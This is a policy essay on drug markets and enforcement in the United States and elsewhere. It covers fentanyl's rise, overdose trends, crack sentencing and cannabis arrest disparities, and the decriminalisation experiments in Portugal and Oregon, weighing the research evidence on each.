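Becker and colleagues argue that lenient treatment of large traffickers is weak evidence of bribery, because a government that wants to raise drug prices has a legitimate reason to pursue small dealers instead. The street price depends mainly on the costs of the least efficient sellers, who would leave the trade if those costs rose. Arresting a very profitable trafficker may reduce his profits without raising the price.

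### Why fentanyl replaced heroin

Heroin comes from opium poppies, which take months to grow in open fields. Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid, roughly 50 times as strong as heroin by weight, that a chemist can make indoors in a few days. In the 2010s it spread across the United States from the east coast, first in powder that dealers sold as heroin and later in counterfeit pills. Many buyers did not know they were taking it. Deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, rose more than 25-fold in 15 years and peaked at 76,000 in 2023 (Vangelov et al., 2026, *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*).

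Traffickers had a strong financial reason to switch from heroin to fentanyl. Even if a kilogram of each cost them the same, a dose of fentanyl would cost about a fiftieth as much as a dose of heroin. Most of the saving went to importers and wholesalers. In Caulkins and Reuter's heroin example, the import price is a tenth of the street price, so even free heroin at the border would lower the street price by only about 10 percent if other costs stayed the same. This helps explain why sellers led the switch.

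Much of heroin's import price compensated smugglers for their risk, so enforcement increased the advantage of a more compact drug, as the iron law of prohibition predicts. Illegality also made it easier for dealers to sell one drug as another, because inspectors didn't test the powder and buyers couldn't sue.

Lower cost and easier production explain the switch from heroin to fentanyl better than stricter enforcement, which does not account for the timing. The United States had banned heroin for most of a century without a lasting switch. A fentanyl outbreak around Chicago and Detroit in 2005–07 faded after police closed a laboratory in Toluca, Mexico. By the following decade, simpler recipes had spread and Chinese companies were selling fentanyl and its ingredients online.

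Controls on prescription opioids may have helped prepare the market for fentanyl. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* reports that US sales of these drugs fell by more than a third between 2011 and 2019, and argues that lower exposure probably prevented some new addictions. But the controls also pushed some people who were already addicted towards heroin, which exposed them to fentanyl when dealers began adding it.

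Enforcement also changed where traffickers made fentanyl. China banned fentanyl-type drugs as a class in 2019, which sharply reduced direct shipments to American buyers. Mexican groups then made most of the fentanyl from precursor chemicals they bought mainly from China.

### Heroin in Australia and opium in Afghanistan

Heroin became scarce across Australia within a few weeks at the start of 2001. Its price rose, its purity fell, and opioid overdose deaths among people aged 15 to 54 fell from 938 in 2000 to 386 in 2001. Some users switched to cocaine or methamphetamine, but opioid deaths stayed low for years.

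Australian police had broken up several large importing groups in the preceding years, so they probably deserve some of the credit. Enforcement was unusually well suited to Australia because all heroin had to arrive by sea or air, most of it came from south-east Asia, and a few large organisations brought in much of it. Breaking up some of them therefore removed a large share of the supply. But opium harvests in Myanmar had also been shrinking, and heroin deaths fell in Vancouver at about the same time without a similar police campaign. Asian traffickers may have had less heroin to sell, or have chosen to sell something else.

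The Taliban achieved a larger cut in production by banning opium poppies in Afghanistan in April 2022. United Nations satellite surveys found that the area under poppies fell from about 233,000 hectares in 2022 to 10,800 in 2023, a drop of 95 percent. The area was still close to its 2023 level in 2025. The Taliban controlled nearly the whole country, could see the fields and could destroy crops without going to court. Afghan farmers lost more than $1 billion of income in the first year.

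Heroin users abroad were affected much less. Traders had stocks left from earlier harvests, and production continued elsewhere, particularly in Myanmar. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that prices in producing countries make up only 1 to 2 percent of retail prices in rich countries. If the opium price rises fivefold and sellers pass on only the extra cost, the retail price of heroin rises by only 4 to 8 percent. A crop ban can have a larger effect if stocks run out and dealers have nothing to sell.

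Caulkins and Reuter had already noted that national successes of this kind were rare. Their examples were Communist China's suppression of opium in the 1950s and a reduction in Myanmar between 1998 and 2007, which an armed movement enforced in the territory it controlled. Both relied on coercion that even modest civil rights would rule out, and Caulkins and Reuter knew of no democratic government that had done the same.

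They thought enforcement had a better chance against small, new markets, where each seller runs a greater risk and buyers have trouble finding another dealer after an arrest. Enforcement may have kept drugs such as PCP, GHB and mescaline from becoming widely used. But few people may have wanted them anyway, and no one can observe the markets that would have grown without a ban.

### The fall in overdose deaths after 2023

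American opioid deaths fell 32 percent, from 79,002 in 2023 to 53,772 in 2024, according to *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions*. Early, incomplete data for 2025 show 39,931 deaths. Vangelov and colleagues argue that a disruption in the fentanyl supply caused much of the decline and may have begun with action by the Chinese government. They used US and Canadian government data and Reddit discussions in which drug users had increasingly reported shortages.

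The purity of fentanyl powder fell from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to 11 percent at the end of 2024. If a gram of powder sold for $100 throughout, the price of a pure gram rose from $400 to about $909. With a price elasticity of −0.5, that increase would cut consumption by about a third, which is close to the fall in deaths. Higher prices are only a plausible explanation, since street prices may have changed and weaker powder is also less likely to kill someone who misjudges a dose.

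Some of the best evidence for a common cause comes from Canada, where deaths fell at about the same time even though American treatment programmes and policing did not cover Canadian drug users. Driscoll (2026), in the University of Maryland's account of the research, says the fall was probably not due to domestic treatment or prevention. The decline also began before President Trump ordered tariffs and strikes on suspected drug boats after returning to office in 2025.

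The timing within the United States fits the shortage explanation less well. *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, a reply to Vangelov and colleagues, points out that some states' death rates peaked as early as 2021 and then fell gradually, whereas a national shortage starting in 2023 should have affected many states at once. The reply also cites the correlation of 0.37 that Vangelov and colleagues found between purity and deaths, which accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation in deaths. Other changes could have produced part of that correlation.

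One such change may be that fewer people were at risk. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* cites survey estimates that the number of Americans with opioid addiction fell from 2.1 million in 2016 to 1.6 million in 2019, and a model published in 2022 that predicted opioid deaths would peak in 2023. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* lists, among other alternative explanations, that many of the people at highest risk had already died. The Cato Institute favours a mixture of causes, including safer patterns of drug use and wider access to naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, but accepts that a temporary shortage may have contributed.

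China's role in the shortage is less certain than the shortage itself. The United States and China agreed to resume cooperation against drugs in November 2023, and China put three fentanyl precursors under legal control in September 2024. Both steps came after deaths had started to fall, so China could have caused the early decline only through less public action against chemical sellers. A disruption inside Mexico could also have caused the shortage. In October 2023, banners in Sinaloa, supposedly from one faction of the cartel, announced a ban on fentanyl there.

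If Chinese controls caused the shortage, they worked because producers relied on a few chemicals from one country whose government could pressure the companies selling them. American police could not have caused such a shortage by arresting dealers. Makers of synthetic drugs can often switch to a chemical that the law does not yet cover, so the shortage might be temporary. A fall in the number of users would probably last longer. Deaths continued to decline in 2025, which is compatible with both explanations.

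## Who was punished under crack and cannabis laws

Long prison terms did little to raise the price of cocaine, and they fell very unequally on the people who sold it. Black people made up 79 percent of the people federal courts sentenced for crack trafficking in 2010, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Report to the Congress* (2015). Crack is powder cocaine cooked with baking soda and water so that it can be smoked, and federal law punished it much more severely than powder. Cannabis law made no such distinction, but police still arrested Black people for possession far more often than white people, who used the drug at a similar rate.

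### The 100-to-1 ratio

The Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1986 set minimum sentences for cocaine trafficking that depended on the drug's form. The five-year minimum began at 5 grams of crack or 500 grams of powder, and the ten-year minimum at 50 grams of crack or 5 kilograms of powder. Five grams of crack is roughly 10 to 50 doses, while 500 grams of powder is several thousand.

Congress passed the law in a hurry. Len Bias, a college basketball star, died after taking cocaine in June 1986, two days after the Boston Celtics drafted him, and early reports wrongly blamed crack. The press covered crack intensely in the months before that autumn's elections, and Congress skipped most of its usual committee hearings. One House bill proposed a ratio of 50 to 1 and several Senate bills proposed 20 to 1, but the Senate then raised it to 100 to 1. Members argued for treating crack more harshly because, among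 other reasons, it was cheap, highly addictive, popular with the young and linked to violent crime, but the record contains no explanation of why they chose 100.

Congress intended the weights to identify important dealers. Robert Byrd, the Senate minority leader, said the ten-year minimum was for "kingpins" and the five-year minimum for middle-level dealers. This worked badly for crack, which dealers usually made near the end of the supply chain. A wholesaler who sold 400 grams of powder stayed below the five-year threshold, but a street dealer who bought 10 grams of it and cooked it into crack exceeded the threshold. Street-level dealing was the most common role among the crack offenders whose files the U.S. Sentencing Commission examined. For equal weights, the rules generally prescribed prison terms three to almost eight times longer for crack than for powder, according to the Commission's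 *Report on Cocaine and Federal Sentencing Policy*.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines, opposed the ratio from 1995. It found that the penalties were harsher than crack's harmfulness justified, applied mostly to low-level offenders and fell mainly on minorities. It voted to set the same guideline penalties for equal weights of crack and powder cocaine, but Congress blocked the change. The commission also set out the case made by supporters of the penalties. They argued that crack had done the most damage in minority communities, which would benefit from strict enforcement. They thought the law was neutral and that more minority defendants were convicted because more minority people sold crack.

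### What changed after 2010

The Fair Sentencing Act of 2010 raised the crack thresholds to 28 and 280 grams and left the powder thresholds unchanged, which cut the powder-to-crack ratio to about 18 to 1. It also abolished the five-year minimum for simple possession of crack. Federal courts sentenced 4,730 people for trafficking crack in 2010 and 2,366 in 2014. The U.S. Sentencing Commission found that crack use continued to decline under the lighter penalties, but it could not tell whether state prosecutors had taken over some of the cases.

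The reform did not make crack defendants more racially mixed. The Black share rose from 79 to 83 percent by 2014 and was still 73 percent in fiscal 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Crack Cocaine Trafficking*. But federal courts sentenced only 472 people for trafficking crack that year. The number of Black people sentenced had fallen from about 3,700 in 2010 to 346. Black people made up 23 percent of powder cocaine defendants in fiscal 2025, according to the Commission's *Drug Offenses Section*.

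Average sentences for crack and powder cocaine are now close. Crack defendants received an average of 70 months in 2025, and powder defendants received 64 months in 2024, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *powder cocaine trafficking*. But the law still treats equal weights very differently. The median crack case in 2025 was at a guideline level that covers 112 to 196 grams of crack. Under the 18-to-1 ratio, it takes about 2 to 3.5 kilograms of powder to reach the same level. Judges sentenced 54 percent of crack defendants below the guidelines for their own reasons, with an average reduction of 49 percent.

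These figures cover only the people who reached federal court, not everyone who sold crack. The Press Herald notes that most crack users have historically been white or Hispanic, yet 77 percent of those convicted of trafficking it in 2020 were Black. Sellers may differ from users, which weakens this contrast as evidence of bias, but it does show that the people who bought crack and those imprisoned for it were largely different groups.

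The ratio is still 18 to 1 in 2026. In 2021 the House of Representatives voted 361 to 66 for the EQUAL Act, which would have abolished it, but the bill stalled in the Senate, as Princeton University (2024) recounts. In testimony, the Justice Department supported the bill and blamed the disparity on misinformation about how cocaine works. A second Senate version expired in January 2025, according to BillTrack50's *S524* (2023).

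Attorney General Merrick Garland had meanwhile acted without Congress, telling prosecutors in December 2022 to handle crack cases like powder cases (Axios, *Garland orders end to cocaine sentencing disparities*, 2022). His successor withdrew that guidance in February 2025. Under the Justice Department's *General Policy Regarding Charging, Plea Negotiations, and Sentencing* (2025), prosecutors are to charge the most serious offence they can readily prove, unless the facts are unusual. A Black street dealer's sentence could therefore depend on which memo was in force when prosecutors charged him.

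### Cannabis use and cannabis arrests

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning group that supports legalisation, compared cannabis arrests in counties across the country in *The War on Marijuana in Black and White* (2013). Using arrests that police reported to the FBI, it calculated that in 2010 police made 716 arrests for cannabis possession per 100,000 Black residents and 192 per 100,000 white residents, a ratio of 3.7 to 1. In a government survey, 14 percent of Black people and 12 percent of white people said they had used cannabis in the past year.

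There were roughly 5.1 arrests a year for every 100 Black users and 1.6 for every 100 white users. Accounting for use lowers the Black-to-white ratio of arrest rates from 3.7 to about 3.2, so differences in use explain only a small part of the gap. Black residents had the higher arrest rate in over 96 percent of counties with more than 30,000 people and a Black population of at least 2 percent.

In a follow-up report, *A Tale of Two Countries* (2020), the ACLU found 568 arrests per 100,000 Black residents and 156 per 100,000 white residents in 2018. The ratio of 3.6 to 1 had barely changed, but the gap between the rates had shrunk by about a fifth. When police make fewer arrests overall, fewer Black people go to jail even if the ratio stays the same.

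County arrest figures can show how common a disparity is, but not what caused it, because they do not include how much cannabis people had, whether they were smoking it in the street, or why an officer stopped them. Someone arrested three times is counted three times. Police often record Hispanic people as white, which probably makes the gap between Black and non-Hispanic white people look smaller than it is. Some survey respondents hide their drug use, and a yearly rate of use counts someone who smokes every day the same as someone who smoked once.

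Police reported about 188,000 cannabis possession arrests to the FBI for 2024, compared with an FBI estimate of more than 600,000 for 2018. Some of the fall may come from missing reports, since the FBI changed its reporting system in 2021 and some large departments were slow to join. The FBI's standard race tables combine all drugs, so they don't show the racial breakdown of cannabis arrests. In 2019 Black people accounted for about 26 percent of all drug arrests and 13 percent of the population.

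### How an equal law produced unequal arrests

Some drug users are easier for police to see than others. In *Racial differences in marijuana-users' risk of arrest in the United States*, Ramchand, Pacula and Iguchi (2006) used a national survey to compare how people bought cannabis. Black users were about twice as likely as white users to buy outdoors (31 against 14 percent) and three times as likely to buy from a stranger (30 against 9 percent). A student who buys from a friend in a dormitory is unlikely to meet an undercover officer. Officers who arrested people only when they saw a sale would therefore arrest Black buyers at a higher rate, even if they didn't consider race.

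Police also spend more time in some districts than in others, often because residents report more violence there. Suppose the same number of people carry cannabis in two neighbourhoods. If police search 1,000 people a year in the first and 200 in the second, and 5 percent of those searched in each are carrying it, they will make 50 arrests in the first and 10 in the second. The arrest records will then make cannabis look five times as common in the first, and a commander who relies on them will have a reason to keep sending officers there.

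Arrest targets encourage police to pursue possession cases, which take little investigation because the evidence is in the suspect's pocket. New York State made possessing a small amount of cannabis a minor violation in 1977, but having it in public view remained a crime. *Marijuana Arrest Crusade* (Levine and Small, 2008) counted more than 353,000 possession arrests in New York City from 1997 to 2006, eleven times as many as in the previous decade. More than four in five of those arrested were Black or Hispanic. Officers sometimes told people to empty their pockets and then arrested them for displaying cannabis, until the police commissioner ordered them to stop in 2011.

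Pressure for numbers also affected whom police stopped. In *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), a federal judge considered 4.4 million street stops. Over 80 percent were of Black or Hispanic people, and about 12 percent led to an arrest or a summons. She found that commanders had pushed officers to make more stops without adequately checking whether the stops were lawful, and that the city had violated the constitutional rights of the people stopped. The stops were meant to find weapons and prevent many kinds of crime, so they do not measure drug enforcement alone.

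A defendant who is too poor to pay bail may have to wait in jail for his trial, while a guilty plea could let him go home that day. *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, 2017) compared similar defendants in misdemeanor cases in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Those held in jail before trial were 25 percent more likely to plead guilty than those who were released. Some innocent people plead guilty. Courts in the same county later cleared more than a hundred people who had pleaded guilty to drug possession before a laboratory found that the seized material contained no drugs.

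### Do offending and neighbourhood explain the gap?

In *Examining Racial Disparities in Drug Arrests*, Mitchell and Caudy (2015) tested whether drug use, drug selling, other crimes and type of neighbourhood could explain the disparities. They used young people's answers to a national survey that followed them for years. Black respondents were still much more likely to report a drug arrest after the researchers accounted for all four factors. They concluded that racial bias in policing was a likely cause.

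This is better evidence than the ACLU's ratios because it compares individuals who report similar behaviour. It still depends on honest answers about crime. Broad neighbourhood measures also do not show whether someone sold drugs on a corner or from an apartment, and the survey on buying suggests that this matters. The unexplained difference could therefore partly reflect how visible the selling was, as well as bias.

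*Race, Drugs, and Policing* (Beckett, Nyrop and Pfingst, 2006) combined a survey of people at Seattle needle exchanges with observations of street drug markets. Most crack sellers were Black, but most sellers of heroin, powder cocaine, methamphetamine and ecstasy seemed to be white. Yet 64 percent of the people police arrested for delivering these five drugs were Black, in a city that was about 8 percent Black. The paper attributed the gap to police concentrating on crack, outdoor sales and the racially mixed city centre, and found that neither public complaints nor the violence of the crack trade adequately explained these priorities.

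Seattle is one city with an unusually small Black population, and users at needle exchanges may not know the whole market. Still, the finding helps connect explanations that people often treat as rivals. Even if police treat sellers of every race alike within a crack market, the choice to target that market over a mostly white heroin market determines much of who goes to prison. Officials can defend that choice if the crack market does more harm, but it is biased if they make it because of the sellers' race.

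### Black support for stricter enforcement

Many Black officials and residents asked for tougher policing. James Forman Jr., a law professor and former public defender, tells their history in *Locking Up Our Own* (2017), mainly using the example of Washington, D.C. In 1975 a proposal to replace jail with a fine for cannabis possession failed in the majority-Black city after Black clergy and some Black politicians opposed it. They had watched heroin spread through their neighbourhoods and feared that cannabis would lead young people to it. In 1982 the city's voters approved mandatory minimum sentences for drug dealing and armed crime, with 72 percent in favour.

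National politicians were divided too. Eleven of the 21 Black members of the House voted for the 1986 law, according to Randall Kennedy's *Race, Crime, and the Law* (1997). Few people at the time described its crack penalties as an attack on Black Americans.

They were responding to real harm. *Measuring Crack Cocaine and Its Impact* (Fryer, Heaton, Levitt and Murphy, 2013) reports that the homicide rate of Black males aged 14 to 17 more than doubled between 1984 and 1994, and estimates that crack accounted for much of the increase. Dealers fought over corners near the homes of people who had nothing to do with drugs. Illegality helped make the trade violent, but residents in 1988 did not have the option of a peaceful legal market, and could either ask the police to remove the dealers or put up with them.

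Forman points out that the same residents also asked for jobs, better schools and drug treatment, and mostly got police and prisons. Supporting enforcement therefore did not mean they supported every sentence the courts imposed. Even when people were later angry at the police, most still wanted them in their area. In a Gallup poll in the summer of 2020, after a police officer murdered George Floyd, 81 percent of Black Americans wanted police to spend at least as much time in their area as they already did.

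### Trust in the police and obedience to the law

Heavy street enforcement probably made the people who experienced it trust the police less. Tyler, Fagan and Geller surveyed 1,261 New York men aged 18 to 26 for *Street Stops and Police Legitimacy* (2014). Men whom police had stopped more often saw the police as less legitimate, particularly if they thought officers had treated them unfairly or broken the law. The survey cannot prove that the stops came before the distrust, since men who already distrusted police may have behaved in ways that drew their attention or remembered stops more bitterly.

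In *The criminogenic and psychological effects of police stops* (2019), Del Toro and colleagues followed Black and Latino schoolboys to see whether being stopped by police also changed their behaviour. The more often police stopped boys, the more law-breaking the boys reported 6, 12 and 18 months later. Their earlier law-breaking did not predict how often police would stop them, which makes it less likely that police had simply picked out the worst offenders. The distress that stops caused seemed to explain part of the link. But the study relied on the boys' own reports of stops and offences, and other differences between the boys could have affected both.

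The evidence on obedience is weaker than the evidence on trust. Nagin and Telep (2017), in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance*, reviewed research on whether fairer policing makes people obey the law more. They found many correlations, but little proof that changing how police treat people changes how much crime those people commit. Most of this research concerns police stops in general, so it doesn't show that drug laws caused all of the distrust or that ending them would soon restore trust.

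### Legalisation and federal cannabis law in 2026

Support for legal cannabis rose from 12 percent in Gallup's 1969 poll to 25 percent in 1995 and 50 percent in 2011. It peaked at 70 percent in 2023 and fell to 64 percent by 2025. Enforcement was one of several reasons for the rise. In a 2019 Gallup poll, 86 percent of supporters called medical benefits a very important reason, and 70 percent said the same about freeing police to deal with other crimes. Medical sales, which California voters approved in 1996, also let people see a legal trade before they voted on a recreational one.

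States relaxed their cannabis laws before the federal government did, much as some states stopped enforcing Prohibition in the 1920s. Twenty-four states and the District of Columbia now allow adults to use cannabis recreationally, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Justice Department reclassifies marijuana products*. Police searches of drivers fell sharply in the first two of these states. Federal prosecutors also pursued fewer cannabis cases while the federal ban remained. Federal courts sentenced 995 people for trafficking cannabis in fiscal 2021 and 383 in fiscal 2025, according to The Marijuana Herald's *Federal Marijuana Trafficking Cases Fall to Historic Low, Down 62% Since 2021*. About 42 percent of the cannabis defendants in 2025 were Black.

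In April 2026 the Justice Department moved state-licensed medical cannabis, and cannabis products approved by the Food and Drug Administration, from Schedule I to Schedule III. Schedule I is for drugs the government considers to have no accepted medical use. The order did not legalise recreational cannabis, and neither would extending it to all cannabis. According to Tobacco Reporter's *DEA Backs Cannabis’ Medical Utility at Hearings* (2026), a wider change would mainly give state-licensed sellers a large tax cut, because federal law denies normal business deductions to anyone selling a Schedule I or II drug.

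The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) held hearings on that wider change from 29 June to 15 July. Mondaq's *Law And Politics* reports that all seven participants the DEA admitted from outside the government opposed the change, although about 70 percent of nearly 43,000 public comments had supported it. Commenters chose to take part, so the 70 percent does not measure public opinion. *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026) reports that both sides had filed their final briefs by 6 November and that the judge had yet to decide.

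Opponents have also asked the federal appeals court in Washington to reverse the medical order, arguing that the process was unlawful (Reisman, 2026, *Anti-Pot Coalition Says DOJ's Rescheduling Is Fatally Flawed*). On 25 November the same court temporarily suspended new DEA rules for medical cannabis, which several businesses had said would devastate their industry (Reisman, 2026, *DC Circ. Pauses DEA Medical Marijuana Guidance*). A person caught with recreational cannabis can still face federal charges, even in a state where he bought it legally.

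## What happened when Portugal and Oregon ended criminal penalties for possession

Portugal in 2001 and Oregon in 2021 decriminalised possession of all drugs, including heroin and cocaine. Decriminalisation removes criminal penalties for possession or use but keeps supply illegal, so it left drug users in roughly the position of American drinkers in the 1920s. The two cases offer evidence about how much punishing users adds to the effect of a ban on selling. Portugal has kept its law for more than twenty years, but Oregon restored criminal penalties in less than four.

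### Portugal's 2001 law

Portugal changed its law during a heroin epidemic. Vieira and Faria (2022) estimate in *Portugal and It's Drugs Policy* that 0.5 to 1 percent of the population used heroin in the 1990s. In 1999 the country had the European Union's highest rate of HIV among people who inject drugs, according to *Overview of harm reduction in prisons in seven European countries*.

Since July 2001, drug possession in Portugal has been an administrative offence if the person has no more than an average user would take in ten days. For cannabis the limit is 25 grams, or 5 grams of hashish, according to the review *Non-medical cannabis use*. Police who find someone with an amount within these limits order them to appear within 72 hours before a Dissuasion Commission, a local panel of three that usually includes a lawyer and people trained in health or social work. The panel asks about the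 person's drug use and can suspend the case, suggest treatment, or impose a fine or another penalty, such as a ban on practising certain professions, but it cannot send anyone to prison.

*Does decriminalization cause more drug overdose deaths?* (Spencer, 2022) notes that decriminalization was one of 13 strategies that Portugal adopted in 1999, and that the government also planned to double public spending on prevention and treatment over five years. The number of people in treatment rose from about 24,000 in 1998 to about 38,500 in 2008.

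### Drug use and harm in Portugal after 2001

Stevens and Hughes (2010), in *What can we learn from the Portuguese decriminalization of illicit drugs?*, compared Portugal with Spain and Italy. They found that Portugal had no major increase in drug use, and that problematic use, drug-related harm and overcrowding in the criminal justice system fell. In official surveys, the share of people aged 15 to 64 who had used an illegal drug in the past year was 3.4 percent in 2001 and 3.7 percent in 2007. New HIV diagnoses among drug users fell from 907 in 2000 to 267 in 2008. Police sent about 14,000 people to criminal court for drug offences in 2000 and around 5,500 a year after the reform.

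The fall in court cases followed directly from the new law, but the fall in infections probably resulted more from treatment and clean needles. Portuguese pharmacies had run a needle exchange since 1993. Courts had rarely jailed people for possession alone before 2001, so the law reduced users' risk of prison less than its wording suggests. The strongest conclusion is that Portugal stopped prosecuting users and expanded treatment without a surge in drug use.

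Portugal later became less lenient. In 2008 its Supreme Court ruled that possessing more than ten days' supply for one's own use was still a crime. According to *20 years of Portuguese drug policy*, punishment of users increased over the next decade and included some jail terms. Parliament responded in 2023 by making possession above the ten-day limit only a sign of possible dealing, which the user can rebut.

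Treatment also came under strain during the debt crisis, when the government dissolved the national drug institute and moved its clinics to regional health authorities. Many people in the field blamed this for longer waits. By 2023 residents of Porto were complaining about people injecting and smoking drugs in the street, and the mayor wanted to criminalize drug use in some public places. Portugal had about 80 overdose deaths that year, its most in over a decade, but that is still less than 1 per 100,000 people. Willamette Week's *Overdose Deaths Plummet but Oregon Rate Still High* (2026) gives Oregon's rate as 40 per 100,000. Much of the difference is due to fentanyl, which is rare in Portugal.

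### Oregon's citations and its treatment line

Oregon voters approved Measure 110 in November 2020 with 58 percent in favour. From February 2021, a person caught with a small amount of any drug received a $100 citation and could avoid paying by completing a health assessment offered through a telephone line. State auditors counted 119 calls to the line in its first 15 months, at a cost of more than $7,000 per call.

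People had little reason to call, because the law set no penalty for ignoring the citation. In the deterrence formula, a fine that nobody has to pay adds nothing to the expected penalty, however many citations the police write. Portugal also stopped treating users as criminals, but it required them to meet someone who could offer treatment.

The treatment money also came late. Measure 110 set aside about $300 million every two years for treatment and recovery services, but Spencer reports that the state had paid out only $40 million by June 2022. Oregon had ranked last in the country for access to drug and alcohol treatment in 2020. So for the measure's first 18 months, Oregon mostly tested decriminalisation without the services meant to accompany it.

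### Why the overdose studies disagree

Overdose deaths in Oregon rose steeply after Measure 110 took effect, but fentanyl reached the state's drug supply at almost the same time. To separate their effects, researchers have to estimate how many people would have died without the law.

Spencer used a method called synthetic control. He averaged other states, with weights chosen so that the average closely followed Oregon's overdose rate before decriminalisation. This "synthetic Oregon" had 796 accidental overdose deaths from February to December 2021, and the real Oregon had 977. Spencer attributed the difference of 181 deaths, or 23 percent, to Measure 110. He repeated the calculation for each other state as if it had decriminalised drugs, and none departed as sharply from its own earlier trend.

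Joshi and colleagues (2023) also used synthetic control but found no association between the law and overdose deaths. According to Levinson (2023) at Oregon Public Broadcasting, they compared Oregon with 13 states whose overdose rates had been similar over the previous three years. They also counted intentional overdoses, which Spencer left out. Both studies had only about a year of data, so modest differences in method could change the result.

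The choice of comparison states matters because fentanyl spread from east to west. It took over much of New England's drug supply in 2014, but not Oregon's until 2021. An eastern state with the same overdose rate as Oregon in 2019 might already have had its steepest rise in deaths. A comparison group of such states would predict flat death rates for Oregon just as fentanyl was spreading there, so the estimated effect of Measure 110 would include the rise in deaths caused by fentanyl.

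*Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon* (Zoorob, Park and colleagues, 2024) adjusted for the share of drug samples seized by police that contained fentanyl. Without this adjustment, Oregon had 1.83 more overdose deaths per 100,000 people every six months than the model predicted, or about 310 extra deaths in 2021 and 2022. With it, Oregon had slightly fewer deaths than predicted. The margin of error ran from 289 fewer deaths to 117 more, so the study did not detect an increase but could not rule out a modest one.

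Hall, Hansen and Matsuzawa (2026), in *Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses*, extended the data through 2023 and estimated 1,186 extra deaths in Oregon. They also argue that the share of police drug samples containing fentanyl partly measures policing. Suppose police send a laboratory 1,000 samples, of which 200 contain fentanyl. If they stop arresting people for possession and the number of other samples falls from 800 to 400, the fentanyl share rises from 20 to 33 percent, even though there is no more fentanyl on the street. A researcher who adjusts for this share could then wrongly attribute to fentanyl deaths that decriminalisation caused.

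City Journal's *No, Seriously, Decriminalizing Drugs Kills People*, which opposes decriminalisation, reports that Hall and colleagues still found extra deaths when they measured fentanyl's spread by the number of fentanyl samples per resident or by fentanyl's share of opioid samples. But police who arrest fewer users also collect fewer fentanyl samples, so the number per resident could understate fentanyl's spread and make Measure 110 look more deadly than it was. This affects the opioid share less, provided that arrests fell about equally for heroin and fentanyl.

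Adjusting for fentanyl would also hide some of the law's effect if decriminalisation had helped fentanyl spread. Zoorob and colleagues doubt that it did, because fentanyl surged in all four neighbouring states at about the same time. City Journal replies that Hall and colleagues found no comparable rise in deaths in three of those neighbours, California, Nevada and Idaho. Reason's *No, a New Study Does Not 'Lay To Rest' the Debate* (2026), written by a supporter of legalisation, points to Alaska, which had not decriminalised drugs. Fentanyl also arrived late there, and deaths per person rose at least as much as in Oregon between 2019 and 2023.

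It is also unclear how Measure 110 would have caused deaths. Spencer suggests that people may have used more drugs once they no longer feared punishment, or that fewer reached treatment through the courts. New users can explain little of the rise. Reason cites a 2023 survey of nearly 500 drug users in eight Oregon counties. Only 1.5 percent had started using drugs since the law passed. Existing users may have taken more drugs, or spent less time in jail, where drugs are harder to get.

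None of these studies shows that Measure 110 saved lives in its first years. The evidence is consistent with anything from little or no effect to an increase in deaths of more than a third, depending on how researchers account for fentanyl. Hansen told Reason (*Did Decriminalizing Drugs Lead to More Deaths in Washington and Oregon?*, 2026) that fentanyl caused most of the rise and that his paper does not end the debate.

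### Why Oregon restored penalties

By August 2023, 64 percent of Oregonians polled wanted to repeal decriminalisation at least in part, according to Gazeta's *O que levou ao fim de experimento para descriminalizar drogas pesadas*. Voters could see people smoking fentanyl on the pavements of central Portland. The pandemic had worsened homelessness, so more people were using drugs in public. Overdose deaths were rising too, which made it easy to believe that the new law had caused all of this, and voters could not observe how Oregon would have fared without it.

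Portland State University's *PSU Researchers Release Final Report in Landmark Project* found little evidence that Measure 110 had increased crime or overdose deaths. But the measure took away the possession charge, which had been easy for police to bring against people using drugs in public. A citation did not make someone smoking fentanyl in a doorway leave. Portland's council voted in September 2023 to ban public use of hard drugs, but state law prevented cities from enforcing such a ban. Oregon could have outlawed public use and left private possession decriminalised. Brookings (2024) similarly treats open-air drug markets as a separate policing problem.

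Oregon's legislature made possession a crime again from September 2024, with up to six months in jail for people who did not meet conditions such as accepting treatment. It also paid counties to set up deflection programmes, which send people to treatment instead of prosecuting them. Twenty-eight of the 36 counties took part. The Oregon Criminal Justice Commission counted 2,860 referrals between September 2024 and November 2025, or about 190 a month.

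Results have varied widely between counties. Multnomah County, which includes Portland, spent $3.8 million on a centre where police could bring drug users. On average, only one or two people arrived each day, and very few went on to receive the treatment or other service the programme required, according to Willamette Week's *After Anemic Early Results, Multnomah County Updated Its Program* (2026). Neighbouring Washington County prosecuted people who did not engage with treatment, and spent $1,000 on cheap phones so that counsellors could reach patients when a bed became free. Willamette Week's *The Solution to Multnomah County’s Struggles With Compulsory Drug Rehab* (2026) quotes a Multnomah commissioner who thought Washington County's programme was getting better results. But Washington County had a much smaller drug problem, with 76 overdose deaths in a year compared with Multnomah's 448.

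Oregon's overdose deaths fell from more than 1,800 in 2023 to more than 1,500 in 2024 and about 1,100 in 2025, according to preliminary figures in Jefferson Public Radio's *Overdose deaths in Oregon drop second year in a row* (2026). Penalties returned two thirds of the way through 2024, so they cannot explain much of that year's decline. Deaths had also been falling nationally since mid-2023. In neighbouring Washington State, where a court ruling had briefly decriminalised possession, Zoorob and colleagues found that deaths rose faster after the legislature restored penalties in July 2021. Fentanyl was spreading there at the time, so this does not show that the penalties were harmful. The Criminal Justice Commission planned to publish an evaluation of deflection in November 2026.

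### Which effects eased

The clearest effect of ending prosecution for possession was a drop in arrests. Drug possession arrests fell by almost 60 percent in Oregon between 2020 and 2021, compared with about 30 percent nationally. Reason reported that they fell by 91 percent in Washington State during decriminalisation. Arrests there had most heavily affected Black and Native American residents. Selective enforcement therefore harmed fewer people, whether or not the police treated those they still arrested more equally.

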